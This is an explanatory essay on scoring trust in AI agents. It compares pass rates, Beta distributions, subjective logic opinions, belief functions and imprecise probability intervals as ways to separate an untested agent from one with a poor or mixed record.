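# Representing ignorance separately from distrust when scoring AI agents

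## What a single trust score leaves out

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with some autonomy. It takes in information about its surroundings, acts on them, and can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition. A trust score measures how far a person or another program should rely on an agent, usually as a single number. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing agents, adds up ten weighted component scores, for things like planning, memory and security, into a total between 0 and 100. A critical security failure caps the total at 30, regardless of the other scores.

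Whoever reads the score then has to choose whether to let the agent act alone, supervise it, test it further, or block it. Supervising means that a person or a second program checks the work as it goes. Testing further means holding back real work until more trials are done. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, similarly has separate principles for validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight. These choices take different amounts of time and resources, and caution has drawbacks too. In the team game used in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents could spend part of a limited budget on checking their partners. The agent that never came to trust anyone lost every scenario that involved adversity, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.

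### Four agents, one kind of task

An agent's record on one kind of task, such as repairing a reported software bug, is its count of successes (r) and failures (s). The simplest score is the share of tests the agent passed, r/(r + s). For an agent with no tests, that share is 0/0, which is undefined, so the designer has to pick a starting number.

| Agent | Successes (r) | Failures (s) | Score if untested agents start at 0.5 | Score if untested agents start at 0 |
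|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Failing | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Good | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If agents start at 0.5, New and Mixed have the same score, even though Mixed has failed half its tests and New might turn out excellent or useless. If they start at 0, New ranks below Failing, an agent that got three in four bugs wrong.

Designers do make both choices. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory shared by several agents, and its raw score is the first choice: correct answers over total answers, with 0.5 where the total is zero. While an agent is idle, its score also drifts back towards 0.5, halving the gap every 30 days. The drift represents growing uncertainty, which is reasonable. But the system has only one scale, so if Failing is idle for 30 days its score rises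 from 0.25 to 0.375, and after 60 days to about 0.44. For high-stakes uses, the system switches to a more cautious figure, the lower end of a 95% statistical range around the pass rate, which is about 0.68 for Good, 0.22 for Mixed and 0.07 for Failing. The formula divides by the number of tests, so it gives no result for New, and someone again has to fill in a number by hand.

The best-known score with a floor of 0 comes from file-sharing networks. In the method Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina describe in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), each computer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other computer, replaces negative results with 0, and scales the results to add up to 1. Of the four agents, Good gets 1, while New, Mixed and Failing all get 0. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the scaled values do not distinguish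 a stranger from a peer with a poor history. They accepted this drawback because the rest of the computation took less work with scaled values, and in their simulations the network still cut down on fake files.

Allowing negative scores solves half of the problem. The computer scientist Stephen Marsh uses a scale from −1 (distrust) to +1 (trust), and in *Can We See It?* he describes 0 as the point where the information for a judgment is missing. If we map pass rates evenly onto that scale, Failing gets −0.5, which is rightly below New, but Mixed gets 0, the same score as New. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), who worked with 800,000 ratings from the review site Epinions, asked whether a score of 0 means distrust or "no opinion". They kept the two distinct by storing trust and distrust in separate tables, but some of their methods then subtract one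 table from the other. Someone with equal trust and distrust then gets 0, the same score as someone nobody has rated.

### Trust as a belief and trust as a decision

Part of the confusion arises because "trust" has two meanings. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) distinguishes trust as a belief about how reliable a source is from trust as a decision to depend on it. For the belief, it uses the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition, roughly the probability one party assigns to another doing something that the first party's welfare depends on. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) traces the decision sense to the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who saw trust as a choice under uncertainty with possible gains and losses.

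Believing that an agent is reliable is different from being willing to rely on it. A person may believe that an agent succeeds nine times in ten and still refuse to let it handle payroll, because the one failure would do too much damage. The same person may let a barely known agent sort holiday photos. Marsh links the two senses of trust with a "cooperation threshold", the degree of trust above which the decision is to cooperate.

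Marsh and his colleague Mark Dibben also named other parts of the scale. Untrust is trust that is positive but too low for the job at hand. Distrust is an active expectation that the other party will act against one's interests. Mistrust is a mistake in either direction, such as relying on someone who turns out to be a thief or shunning someone who would have done the job well. These terms are useful, but untrust doesn't describe New well, because a score can be positive but below the threshold after no tests or after a thousand.

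From here on, distrust means a belief, based on evidence, that an agent is unreliable, and ignorance means a lack of evidence about whether it is reliable. *Distrust* (Cofta, 2006) also distinguishes the two, arguing that people without evidence are ignorant and can only fall back on a default stance they cannot justify. It argues that the distinction matters in electronic commerce because customers may come to accept a service they trust only a little, but they permanently rule out one they distrust. Cofta's distrust involves an expectation of harm, which is stronger than a belief that an agent gets bugs wrong, but both require evidence.

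### A spread of possible success rates

An agent's results on the same task can vary from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports running five agent configurations on 108 tasks, five times over, and finding that 18 to 46% of the tasks did not stay in one score band. The quantity to estimate is therefore the agent's success rate on a given kind of task. Nobody observes that rate directly, but a handful of tests makes some rates more plausible than others.

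The Beta distribution is the standard way to write this down. It is a curve over all possible success rates p from 0 to 1, higher where the rate is more plausible given the record. If every rate was equally plausible before the first test, the curve after r successes and s failures is

f(p) = pʳ(1 − p)ˢ / C

where C is a constant that makes the total area under the curve equal to 1. Each success multiplies the curve by p, which pushes it towards high rates, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − p, which pushes it the other way. For New, r and s are both 0 and the curve is flat. For Mixed it is a hump centred on 0.5. As tests accumulate at a steady pass rate, the hump gets narrower.

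Many systems use the average of the curve, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), as their trust score. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies it to language models that negotiate with each other over repeated rounds. The added 2 in the denominator keeps a short record from producing an extreme score, so Good gets 0.9 instead of 1. New and Mixed both get 0.5, from 1/2 and 5/10, even though their curves have different widths. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) starts every rating from the same flat curve and warns that single-number estimates are brittle when agents have few and noisy observations of each other.

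Wang and Singh, in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems* (2007), turn the shape of the curve into a number they call certainty: half the total area between the curve and the flat line that stands for knowing nothing. It is 0 for the flat line itself and approaches 1 as evidence piles up. Their own example compares 6 successes in 8 with 69 in 98. The average is 0.70 both times, but certainty rises from 0.46 to 0.70. The four agents come out like this:

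| Agent | Average of the curve | Middle 95% of the curve | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Failing | 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Good | 0.90 | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.68 |

Eight tests is not much. The range for Mixed is still wide, and it overlaps with the ranges of both Failing and Good.

The flat starting curve is an assumption, and often a poor one. A company that has tried 50 similar agents, of which 40 proved reliable, has reason to expect that the next one is more likely than not to be reliable. The base rate, written a, is the assumed probability that an agent is reliable before there is any evidence about it. *PaTAS* (2025), a method for tracking trust through neural networks, defines it similarly. Giving the base rate the customary weight of two imaginary tests makes the average (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2), which is the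 earlier formula when a = 0.5.

A base rate of 0.8 separates New (0.80) from Mixed (0.56), but New then ties with an agent that had four successes in five tests. At a base rate of 0.2, New scores 0.20 and Failing 0.24, so the untested agent is at the bottom again. People also choose base rates in different ways. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that follows how far people trust an AI system, uses 0.35, 0.55 or 0.75 for low, medium or high initial trust on a questionnaire. A newcomer's score is then entirely somebody's prior opinion, and readers can't tell that from the score alone.

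### Three situations and a leftover

Wang and Singh use three quantities instead of one: belief that the other party is good, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is 1 minus certainty. This lets them distinguish trust, where belief is high and the other two are low, from distrust, where disbelief is high and the other two are low. In a third situation, which they call lack of trust "pro or con", uncertainty is high. Good is moving toward trust, Failing is moving toward distrust, and New is a pure case of the third situation.

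With 400 successes and 400 failures, Mixed would have low uncertainty and about equal belief and disbelief, a combination that does not fit anywhere on the list. This is conflict, meaning there is strong evidence on both sides. More tests of the same kind would mostly confirm that conflict, whereas they could move New almost anywhere.

Anyone building a trust framework has to decide whether it should store the difference between ignorance and distrust. They also have to decide whether it should act on that difference, by treating New differently from Mixed or Failing when someone has to allow, supervise, test or block. A system can easily do one without the other. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the code keeps the evidence behind each trust value for its own updates, but the negotiating model gets only the value.

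### The case for one number

Two papers from 1987, both posted online in 2013, give the clearest form of a respectable argument that one number is enough. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, compares an ordinary coin with one made by a crooked gambler. Suppose the gambler's coin is fair with probability 0.8, lands heads 60% of the time with probability 0.1, and lands heads 40% of the time with probability 0.1. Most people feel less sure about this coin, but its chance of heads on the next toss still averages 0.5, so someone betting on that toss should treat the coin as fair.

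*Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg, 2013) generalizes this point. Anyone who spreads belief over several possible success rates has to act on the weighted average of those rates, because an opponent could take their money if they bet on a different figure. Only that average affects the comparison between two actions' expected results. Suppose a repaired bug is worth 100 dollars and a botched repair costs 60. Giving one bug to New is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 dollars on average, and so is giving it to Mixed. For a single task, with no chance to learn anything first, valuing the two agents equally is correct, and a richer notation doesn't change that.

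Pearl explicitly limits his claim about betting to a single event, and he does not deny that people are less sure of the gambler's coin. On his account, being unsure of a probability means expecting it to change a lot as more facts come in. For example, one more failed test lowers New from 0.50 to 0.33, but Mixed only to 0.45. He objects to special notation because an ordinary probability model already contains this information. *PaTAS* states that classical probability cannot represent missing knowledge. That is true of a single probability, but a curve over success rates can represent it, so the remaining dispute is over which form is most convenient to store and combine.

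The chance to learn before deciding can also be worth money. *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (Heckerman and Jimison, 2013) works through a 5,000-dollar bet on a football team with a 0.53 chance of winning. Taken now, the bet is worth 300 dollars on average. But the 0.53 is an average over three open questions: whether the star player is suspended, whether the field is muddy, and whether the players get a bonus. In the worst combination, which has a 0.14 probability, the chance of winning drops to 0.4 and the bet loses 1,000 dollars on average. Someone who can wait for the answers will decline the bet in that case, so waiting is worth 140 dollars, a figure that can't be calculated from the 0.53 alone.

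## Turning a test record into belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, introduced by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang in 1997, is a way of calculating with beliefs when evidence is incomplete. It uses an opinion made up of four numbers (b, d, u, a) instead of a single trust score. For an AI agent, belief b is the support for the claim that the agent will succeed at the next task of a given kind, and disbelief d is the support for the claim that it will fail. Uncertainty u is the share that the evidence leaves open, and b, d and u add up to 1. The fourth number, a, is the base rate.

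The formulas for b, d and u come from the average of the Beta curve, (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2). Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), splits the fraction into two pieces:

(r + 2a)/(r + s + 2) = r/(r + s + 2) + a · 2/(r + s + 2)

The left piece depends on the record alone, and it becomes b. In the right piece, the base rate multiplies a fraction that shrinks as tests accumulate, and this fraction becomes u. Disbelief takes whatever is left. With n for the total number of tests, r + s, the three numbers are:

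b = r/(n + 2), d = s/(n + 2), u = 2/(n + 2)

Adding the pieces back together gives the projected probability, P = b + a·u, the single number to which an opinion reduces. Here are the four agents from the previous section:

| Agent | Successes, failures | b | d | u | P if a = 0.5 | P if a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 4, 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
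| Failing | 2, 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Good | 8, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

New has the vacuous opinion (0, 0, 1, a), as does any agent without a record.

An untested agent's P always equals the base rate a, so it ties with any tested agent whose pass rate is a. Changing the base rate only changes which tested agents it ties with. At 0.5, New has the same P as Mixed, and at 0.25 it has the same P as Failing. The formulas for b, d and u don't include the base rate, so New and Failing have different opinions at any base rate.

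### Opinions as points in a triangle

Every combination of b, d and u is a point in an equilateral triangle. The corners are full disbelief (bottom left), full belief (bottom right) and full uncertainty (top). A point's height above the bottom edge is u. New is at the top corner. The other three agents are on a horizontal line a fifth of the way up, with Failing on the left, Mixed in the middle and Good on the right.

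The bottom edge is also a scale of ordinary probabilities from 0 to 1. A line through the opinion, parallel to the line from the top corner to the base rate a on that scale, meets the bottom edge at P. When a is 0.5, the line from the top corner is vertical, and Mixed lies directly below New. When a is 0.25, the line leans to the left and runs through Failing. All opinions on any one of these parallel lines have the same P, so someone who sees only P can't tell how far up the line an opinion is.

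The middle of the bottom edge is the opinion (0.5, 0.5, 0), a known even chance. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, gives the example of a fair coin, where a probability of 0.5 has no uncertainty. Someone might also put the chance of life on a planet in a particular solar system at 0.5, but that estimate would be very uncertain. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, explain that the vacuous opinion means no evidence, while (0.5, 0.5, 0) means an infinite amount on each side. A failed test therefore lowers New's P but doesn't change the known even chance, because adding one result to an infinite amount of evidence makes no difference.

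Jøsang calls opinions with u = 0 dogmatic and considers them unnatural in practice. No finite number of tests can produce one, and lowering u to 0.01 takes 198 tests.

When two opinions have the same P, Jøsang ranks the less uncertain one higher. He supports this with a choice problem from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet 100 dollars on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities is consistent with both preferences. In subjective logic, red is (1/3, 2/3, 0) and black is (0, 1/3, 2/3) with a base rate of 1/2. Both have P = 1/3, but red ranks higher because its odds are known.

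This reproduces the majority's choice, but only as a tie-breaker. With one more ball in the black-or-yellow group, P would be slightly higher for black than for red, and the ranking would flip. People's dislike of unknown odds is probably stronger than that. For AI agents, the rule ranks Failing above New at a base rate of 0.25. That makes little sense for anyone who can run a few tests first, because New might turn out to be excellent and Failing probably won't.

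### How fast uncertainty falls

The 2 in the formulas is a choice. Škorić and colleagues replace it with a constant c:

b = r/(r + s + c), d = s/(r + s + c), u = c/(r + s + c)

According to their theorem, four simple requirements lead to these formulas, with only c left open. Belief and disbelief must be in the same ratio as successes and failures. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty (u) must add up to 1. Without evidence, u must be 1, and as evidence grows without limit, u must approach 0.

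These requirements are sensible but not quite enough to imply the formulas. Suppose u = 4/(r + s + 2)², and b and d share the rest in the ratio of r to s. This meets all four requirements, but no single c produces it, because u is 0.25 after two tests, which requires c = 2/3, and 0.04 after eight tests, which requires c = 1/3. The error in the proof is inferring that two quantities differ by a constant because their ratio approaches 1. The formulas do follow from the stronger requirement behind Jøsang's split, which is that for every base rate, P must equal the average of a Beta curve in which the base rate counts as c imaginary tests.

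The constant c is also the number of real tests that bring u down to one half. Škorić and colleagues describe it as a soft threshold, beyond which there starts to be enough evidence to form an opinion. The table shows what it does to agents with eight tests, at a base rate of 0.5:

| c | u after 8 tests | P for Failing | P for Good | Tests needed for u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 9 |
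| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 72 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 180 |

For every c, New has u = 1, and u falls with more tests. But the value of u after eight tests depends partly on the choice of c, which is a convention. A company that refuses to deploy agents with u above 0.1 therefore requires 9 tests under one choice of c and 180 under another.

The choice of c can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent passed its only test, another passed 7 out of 10, and the base rate is 0.5 for both. With c = 2, P is 0.67 for both. With c = 1, the agent with one test is ahead, at 0.75 against 0.68. With c = 8, it is behind, at 0.56 against 0.61.

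The usual argument for c = 2 is that it makes the starting curve flat when the base rate is 0.5. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022) explain in *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* that a flat curve requires c to equal the number of possible outcomes. If testers start to record partial success as a third outcome, c becomes 3, and u after eight tests rises from 0.20 to 0.27 just because the grading changed.

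A flat start is not always best. If earlier agents of the same type had similar success rates, a new agent will probably be like them, so c should be large enough that it takes many tests to outweigh the base rate. If their success rates varied widely, a small c is better. A company with records on many similar agents can therefore estimate c instead of using the customary 2.

### Little evidence and conflicting evidence

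Because u depends only on the number of tests, it is 0.2 for Mixed, Failing and Good alike. Wang and Singh consider this a flaw. In their example, Alice has dealt with Bob four times. Their measure of certainty, which compares the Beta curve with a flat line, is 0.54 if all four dealings went the same way, 0.35 if one differed from the other three, and 0.29 if they split evenly. They put Jøsang's certainty, 1 − u, at 0.80 in every case. (They used an older formula with c = 1. With c = 2 it would be 0.67, but still the same in every case.)

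Wang and Singh therefore set u to 1 minus their certainty and divide the certainty between belief and disbelief in the ratio of r + 1 to s + 1. Good gets b = 0.61, d = 0.07 and u = 0.32, so it receives a little disbelief even though it never failed. They prove that different records still give different combinations of b, d and u, so the counts can be recovered, although this takes a numerical search because they know of no formula.

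But their u measures conflict in the evidence as well as lack of it. Mixed, with eight tests, has a certainty of 0.41, and an agent that took only two tests and passed both has nearly the same, 0.38. Someone who sees only u can't tell a split record from a short one. More evidence can also increase u. If Good fails a ninth test, its certainty drops from 0.68 to 0.57.

In *An Unforeseen Equivalence between Uncertainty and Entropy*, Muller makes a similar objection to entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability curve is. Compared with a flat curve, seven successes and no failures give 1.74 bits of information about an agent's success rate, but one additional failure reduces this to 1.15 bits. Muller argues that a measure of uncertainty has to go down whenever evidence comes in. Entropy doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does Wang and Singh's certainty, because a surprising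 result can make the curve wider.

Muller did find one entropy-like measure that passes. It is the average error when one success rate drawn at random from a Beta curve is used to forecast another drawn from the same curve, with error measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory. In natural units, this average is exactly 1/(r + s + 2), or half of Jøsang's u, whatever the mix of successes and failures. Muller admits that the proof gives no insight into why the two coincide. The result does weaken Wang and Singh's complaint that Jøsang's definition is ad hoc, because u is proportional to an average forecasting error.

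An alternative is to leave u alone and add a separate number for conflict. Jøsang, Cho and Chen, in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (2018), call lack of evidence vacuity, which is simply u, and call conflict dissonance. With two outcomes, dissonance is

(b + d) · (1 − |b − d|/(b + d))

which simplifies to twice the smaller of b and d. It is high only when there is a lot of evidence and that evidence is balanced. The table adds two more records for comparison:

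| Successes, failures | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (New) | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4, 4 (Mixed) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 400, 400 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 2, 6 (Failing) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 8, 0 (Good) | 0.2 | 0 |

The opinion about the agent with 400 successes and 400 failures therefore has hardly any ignorance and almost complete conflict. Jøsang and colleagues point out that such an opinion can leave someone unable to decide even though u is close to zero.

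Evidence can conflict in this sense and still be sound. A record of 400 successes and 400 failures is contradictory about whether the next task will go well, but it is excellent evidence that the success rate is close to one half. Conflict can also be a sign that a record combines different kinds of tasks. Suppose Mixed repaired all four bugs in one programming language and none of the four in another. Separate records for the two languages would have no dissonance, but each would contain only four tests, so vacuity would rise from 0.20 to 0.33.

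### Does an opinion match a Beta curve?

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues argue in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* (2014) that parts of subjective logic are badly justified, and they do not recommend it for combining information. One of their main criticisms concerns the link between opinions and Beta curves.

Some critics treat an opinion as a range, with the probability of success somewhere between b and b + u. For Mixed, that is between 0.4 and 0.6. They object that two end points can't determine the shape of a whole curve. That is true, but when the opinion comes from a test record, the counts and the starting assumption determine the curve. The objection is stronger when an expert writes down b, d and u without any counts, because the Beta curve is then an extra assumption.

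The range also doesn't match the curve. Only 47% of the area under Mixed's curve lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so anyone who treats those numbers as limits on the agent's success rate will be far too confident. Jøsang rejects that interpretation because he thinks belief functions can estimate probabilities but not bound them. Dezert and colleagues call his view unconventional and disputable.

They also found three formulas, from different years, for turning an opinion into a Beta curve, and ask which one is correct. The oldest, from 1997, is inconsistent. It sets u to 1/(r + s + 1), which gives the starting assumption the weight of one test, but its Beta curve gives that assumption the weight of two. For Good, at a base rate of 0.5, P would be 0.94, while the curve's average would be 0.90. The next formula removes this mismatch. Dezert and colleagues date it to 2003 and 2004, but it already appears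 in Jøsang's 2001 paper.

They take the last formula from a draft of Jøsang's book and give it without a base rate, but the draft of 18 February 2013 includes one. That draft's formula is the 2001 formula with the 2 replaced by an adjustable weight, normally set to 2. The version they criticize agrees with the draft's formula when the base rate is 0.5 and the weight is 2. So there was one real inconsistency, which Jøsang had fixed by 2001. The changes can still cause trouble in practice, because the opinion (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) stands for four tests if c = 1 and eight if c = 2. Two systems that exchange opinions therefore have to agree on c.

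Another objection, which is correct, is that different opinions can lead to the same curve. For example, four successes and four failures with a base rate of 0.75 give the same Beta curve as five successes and three failures with a base rate of 0.25. The curve alone doesn't show how much of it is evidence and how much is assumption. An opinion does show this, because it lists the base rate separately. Jøsang's claim that opinions and curves correspond one to one holds only if the base rate is stored with the curve.

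The remaining criticisms matter less for test records:

- One of b, d and u is redundant, because they add up to 1. Jøsang says so himself and keeps all three because they make the formulas simpler.
- In 2001, Jøsang derived the base rate from the number of possibilities, which makes it 1/2 for success and failure. Dezert and colleagues object that two sources can't then have different base rates for the same question. In the 2013 draft, however, a base rate can come from statistics, such as how common a disease is, and observers may disagree about it.
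- Jøsang's method for reducing a belief about three or more possibilities to two lacks a solid justification. In an example with an uncertainty of 0.50, his method lowers it to 0.45 and their own alternative lowers it to 0.28. They concede that the practical value of their method remains to be shown. A record of successes and failures needs neither.
- They call Jøsang's rule for combining two opinions illogical, because the product of the two sources' beliefs does not count directly towards the combined belief. But all the rule does is add up the counts. If two testers each see Good pass eight separate tests, the combined belief is 16/18, or 0.89, the same as if one tester had run all 16. Counting the product as well, as the older Dempster's rule does, would give 0.96.

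Jøsang himself reported a different weakness. The match with a Beta curve is exact for a single record, but it can fail in calculations with several opinions. Suppose a job succeeds only if two untested agents both do their part. Combining their vacuous opinions correctly gives P = 0.25, but the exact curve for the joint success rate differs in shape from the combined opinion's Beta curve. Muller notes that the exact result of such a combination is almost never a Beta curve.

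### What an opinion adds to the counts

Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence, can correctly object that they don't need separate numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If they store r, s and the base rate, they can draw the Beta curve, calculate its average and width, and see that New has no tests and Mixed has eight. The opinion adds no information because, for a fixed c, anyone can convert the counts into an opinion and back again using r = c·b/u and s = c·d/u. This agrees with Pearl's argument that an ordinary probability model already holds the information.

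The advantages of an opinion are practical. According to Muller, subjective logic is meant to be understandable to non-experts, and "belief 0.2, disbelief 0.6, uncertainty 0.2" is easier to read than the parameters of a Beta curve. An opinion also lets people who have no counts say "I don't know". Jøsang warns that without this option, analysts may feel forced to make up a probability, which leaves their conclusions no more reliable than the invented input.

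Converting opinions back to counts is a useful check on those that people write by hand. With c = 2, someone who gives an agent the opinion (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) claims to have evidence equivalent to about 1.3 successes and 3.3 failures. If they have never seen the agent at work, they should be able to say where that evidence comes from.

Storing the test counts is safer than storing the opinion. After 800 tests, u is about 0.0025, which a system that rounds to two decimals will save as 0.00. The stored opinion then represents an infinitely long record, so if the agent later starts to fail, no number of new failures will change it.

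## Belief functions and probability intervals

Two theories older than subjective logic can also represent ignorance, and neither needs a base rate. Belief functions assign evidence to sets of possibilities, and imprecise probability replaces a single probability with a range. For a simple test record, both can give the same numbers as an opinion, but the numbers mean different things.

### Evidence for "either"

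Arthur Dempster laid the groundwork for belief functions in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed them into a general theory of evidence in 1976. Suppose an agent will either succeed at its next task ("reliable") or fail ("unreliable"). A belief function divides one unit of mass among three sets: "reliable" alone, "unreliable" alone, and "either", which contains both. Mass on "either" is the part of the evidence that doesn't favour one possibility over the other.

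Two sums follow from the masses. As He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *FNBT*, define them, belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that imply it, and plausibility is the total mass on sets that are compatible with it. With m for mass:

belief(reliable) = m(reliable)

plausibility(reliable) = m(reliable) + m(either) = 1 − m(unreliable)

If the masses for Failing are 0.2 on "reliable", 0.6 on "unreliable" and 0.2 on "either", then "reliable" has belief 0.2 and plausibility 0.4, and "unreliable" has belief 0.6 and plausibility 0.8. The two beliefs add up to 0.8, whereas the probabilities of success and failure must add up to 1. New has all its mass on "either", so each possibility has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

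These masses are the b, d and u of the previous section. With two possibilities, an opinion without its base rate is a belief function. With more possibilities, mass can also go to sets that contain several possibilities but not all of them. If testers grade results as full success, partial success or failure, a log showing only that the agent didn't crash might support "full or partial success" without favouring either grade.

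The masses can also come from sources other than test counts. Suppose a vendor sends a log that proves the agent reliable if it is genuine and proves nothing if it is forged. Someone who thinks the log is genuine with probability 0.7 puts 0.7 on reliable, 0.3 on "either" and nothing on unreliable. The 0.3 is the probability that the log is worthless as evidence, not the probability that the agent will fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief describes belief in this theory as the degree to which the evidence supports a claim.

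### A set of probabilities

Imprecise probability represents a person's beliefs as a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise probability and all see the same evidence. The lowest and highest probabilities in the set are its lower and upper bounds. Both bounds are 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, but they can be 0 and 1 for a coin of unknown bias.

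The statistician Peter Walley interprets the bounds as betting limits. For a ticket that pays 1 dollar if an agent repairs the next bug, the lower bound is the highest price at which a person would buy, and the upper bound is the lowest price at which they would sell. Someone with the interval 0.2 to 0.4 for Failing buys at up to 20 cents, sells at 40 cents or more, and does neither in between. With the interval 0 to 1 for New, they don't trade at any price between 0 and 1 dollar. A single probability doesn't allow abstaining in this way, because at any price at least one side of the bet looks acceptable.

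Every belief function is the lower bound of some set of probabilities. With two possibilities, the lower bound of any set of probabilities is also a belief function. For example, if the probability of one possibility is between 0.2 and 0.4, the masses are 0.2 on that possibility, 0.6 on the other and 0.2 on the pair. With three possibilities, the lower bound may not be a belief function. Suppose two of three grades are equally likely and the third is impossible, but nobody knows which grade is the impossible one. Each single grade has a lower bound of 0 and each pair has a lower bound of 0.5. A belief function would need a mass of 0.5 on each of the three pairs, which adds up to 1.5, but masses must sum to 1.

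### Walley's interval for a test record

To turn a record into an interval, Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), uses what statisticians call the imprecise Dirichlet model. With two outcomes, each committee member starts with a Beta curve. The members have different base rates, but they all give their base rate the weight of k imaginary tests. After r successes in n tests, a member with base rate a puts the probability of another success at

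(r + k·a)/(n + k)

This grows with a, so the lowest value is at a = 0 and the highest at a = 1. The interval therefore runs

from r/(n + k) to (r + k)/(n + k)

The base rates come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 but never reach them, so the end points are limits. The interval's width is k/(n + k). When k = 2, the interval runs from b to b + u, so its width is u.

| Agent | Successes, failures | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 |
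|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0, 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Mixed | 4, 4 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Failing | 2, 6 | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.63 |
| Good | 8, 0 | 0.89 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |

In this table, a wide interval indicates ignorance and a low one indicates distrust. A narrow interval near the middle indicates conflict. For example, 400 successes and 400 failures give an interval of 0.499 to 0.501 with k = 2. Failing's interval lies inside New's, so the intervals don't rank either agent above the other.

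In this model, b and b + u are the lowest and highest projected probabilities that any base rate can produce. For Mixed, these are 0.4 and 0.6. Critics of subjective logic had read the range from b to b + u as limits on the agent's success rate.

Walley's main example is a bag of marbles. In the version in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006), six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the question is how likely red is on a future draw. Lee, in *example*, calculates an interval of 0.125 to 0.375 with k = 2. A flat starting curve gives 0.25 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", 0.22 if they are red, green and blue, and 0.20 if there is a fourth colour that nobody has drawn. Walley argues that the answer shouldn't depend on how people divide up the possibilities, and his interval doesn't. If testers start to record partial success as a separate grade, Good's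 interval for full success stays at 0.8 to 1. The choice of k is still a convention, like the choice of c in the previous section.

### What the base rate adds

For Failing, the numbers 0.2 and 0.4 have three meanings. In Shafer's theory, 0.2 is how strongly the evidence supports success, and 0.4 is how plausible success remains given the evidence. In Walley's theory, they are a buying price and a selling price. In subjective logic, they are the means of the Beta distribution, a second-order probability, at base rates of 0 and 1.

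The base rate determines one point in the interval, which makes it possible to rank all the agents. It also brings in information from outside the record. For example, the company that has tried 50 similar agents can put New at 0.8, while Walley's interval for New is still 0 to 1. Walley designed the model for cases without prior information, so it doesn't use what the company knows about the other 50 agents.

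One compromise is to use a range of base rates. With base rates from 0.7 to 0.9 and k = 2, New gets 0.70 to 0.90 and Failing gets 0.34 to 0.38. This uses the evidence from the earlier agents without treating 0.8 as exact. But New's interval is only 0.2 wide, the same as Mixed's in the table above, so the width no longer shows how little anyone has tested New.

An interval can even have zero width before any tests. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses an urn of biased coins in which, for every coin that favours heads, another favours tails equally. The probability of heads for a randomly chosen coin is exactly 0.5, even though nobody has tossed it. A system that needs to measure how much an agent has been tested should therefore use n rather than the width of an interval.

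### Smets's pignistic probability

Philippe Smets accepted that people often need a single probability to make a decision, but he thought they should calculate it only at that point. Until then, they should keep their beliefs as a belief function. To get the single number, they divide the mass on each set equally among its members. He called the result the pignistic probability, from the Latin *pignus*, a bet. With two possibilities it is

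m(reliable) + m(either)/2 = b + u/2

This equals the projected probability P = b + a·u when the base rate is 1/2 or u is 0. New and Mixed therefore tie again at 0.5, and anyone who stores only this number loses the belief function's distinction between them.

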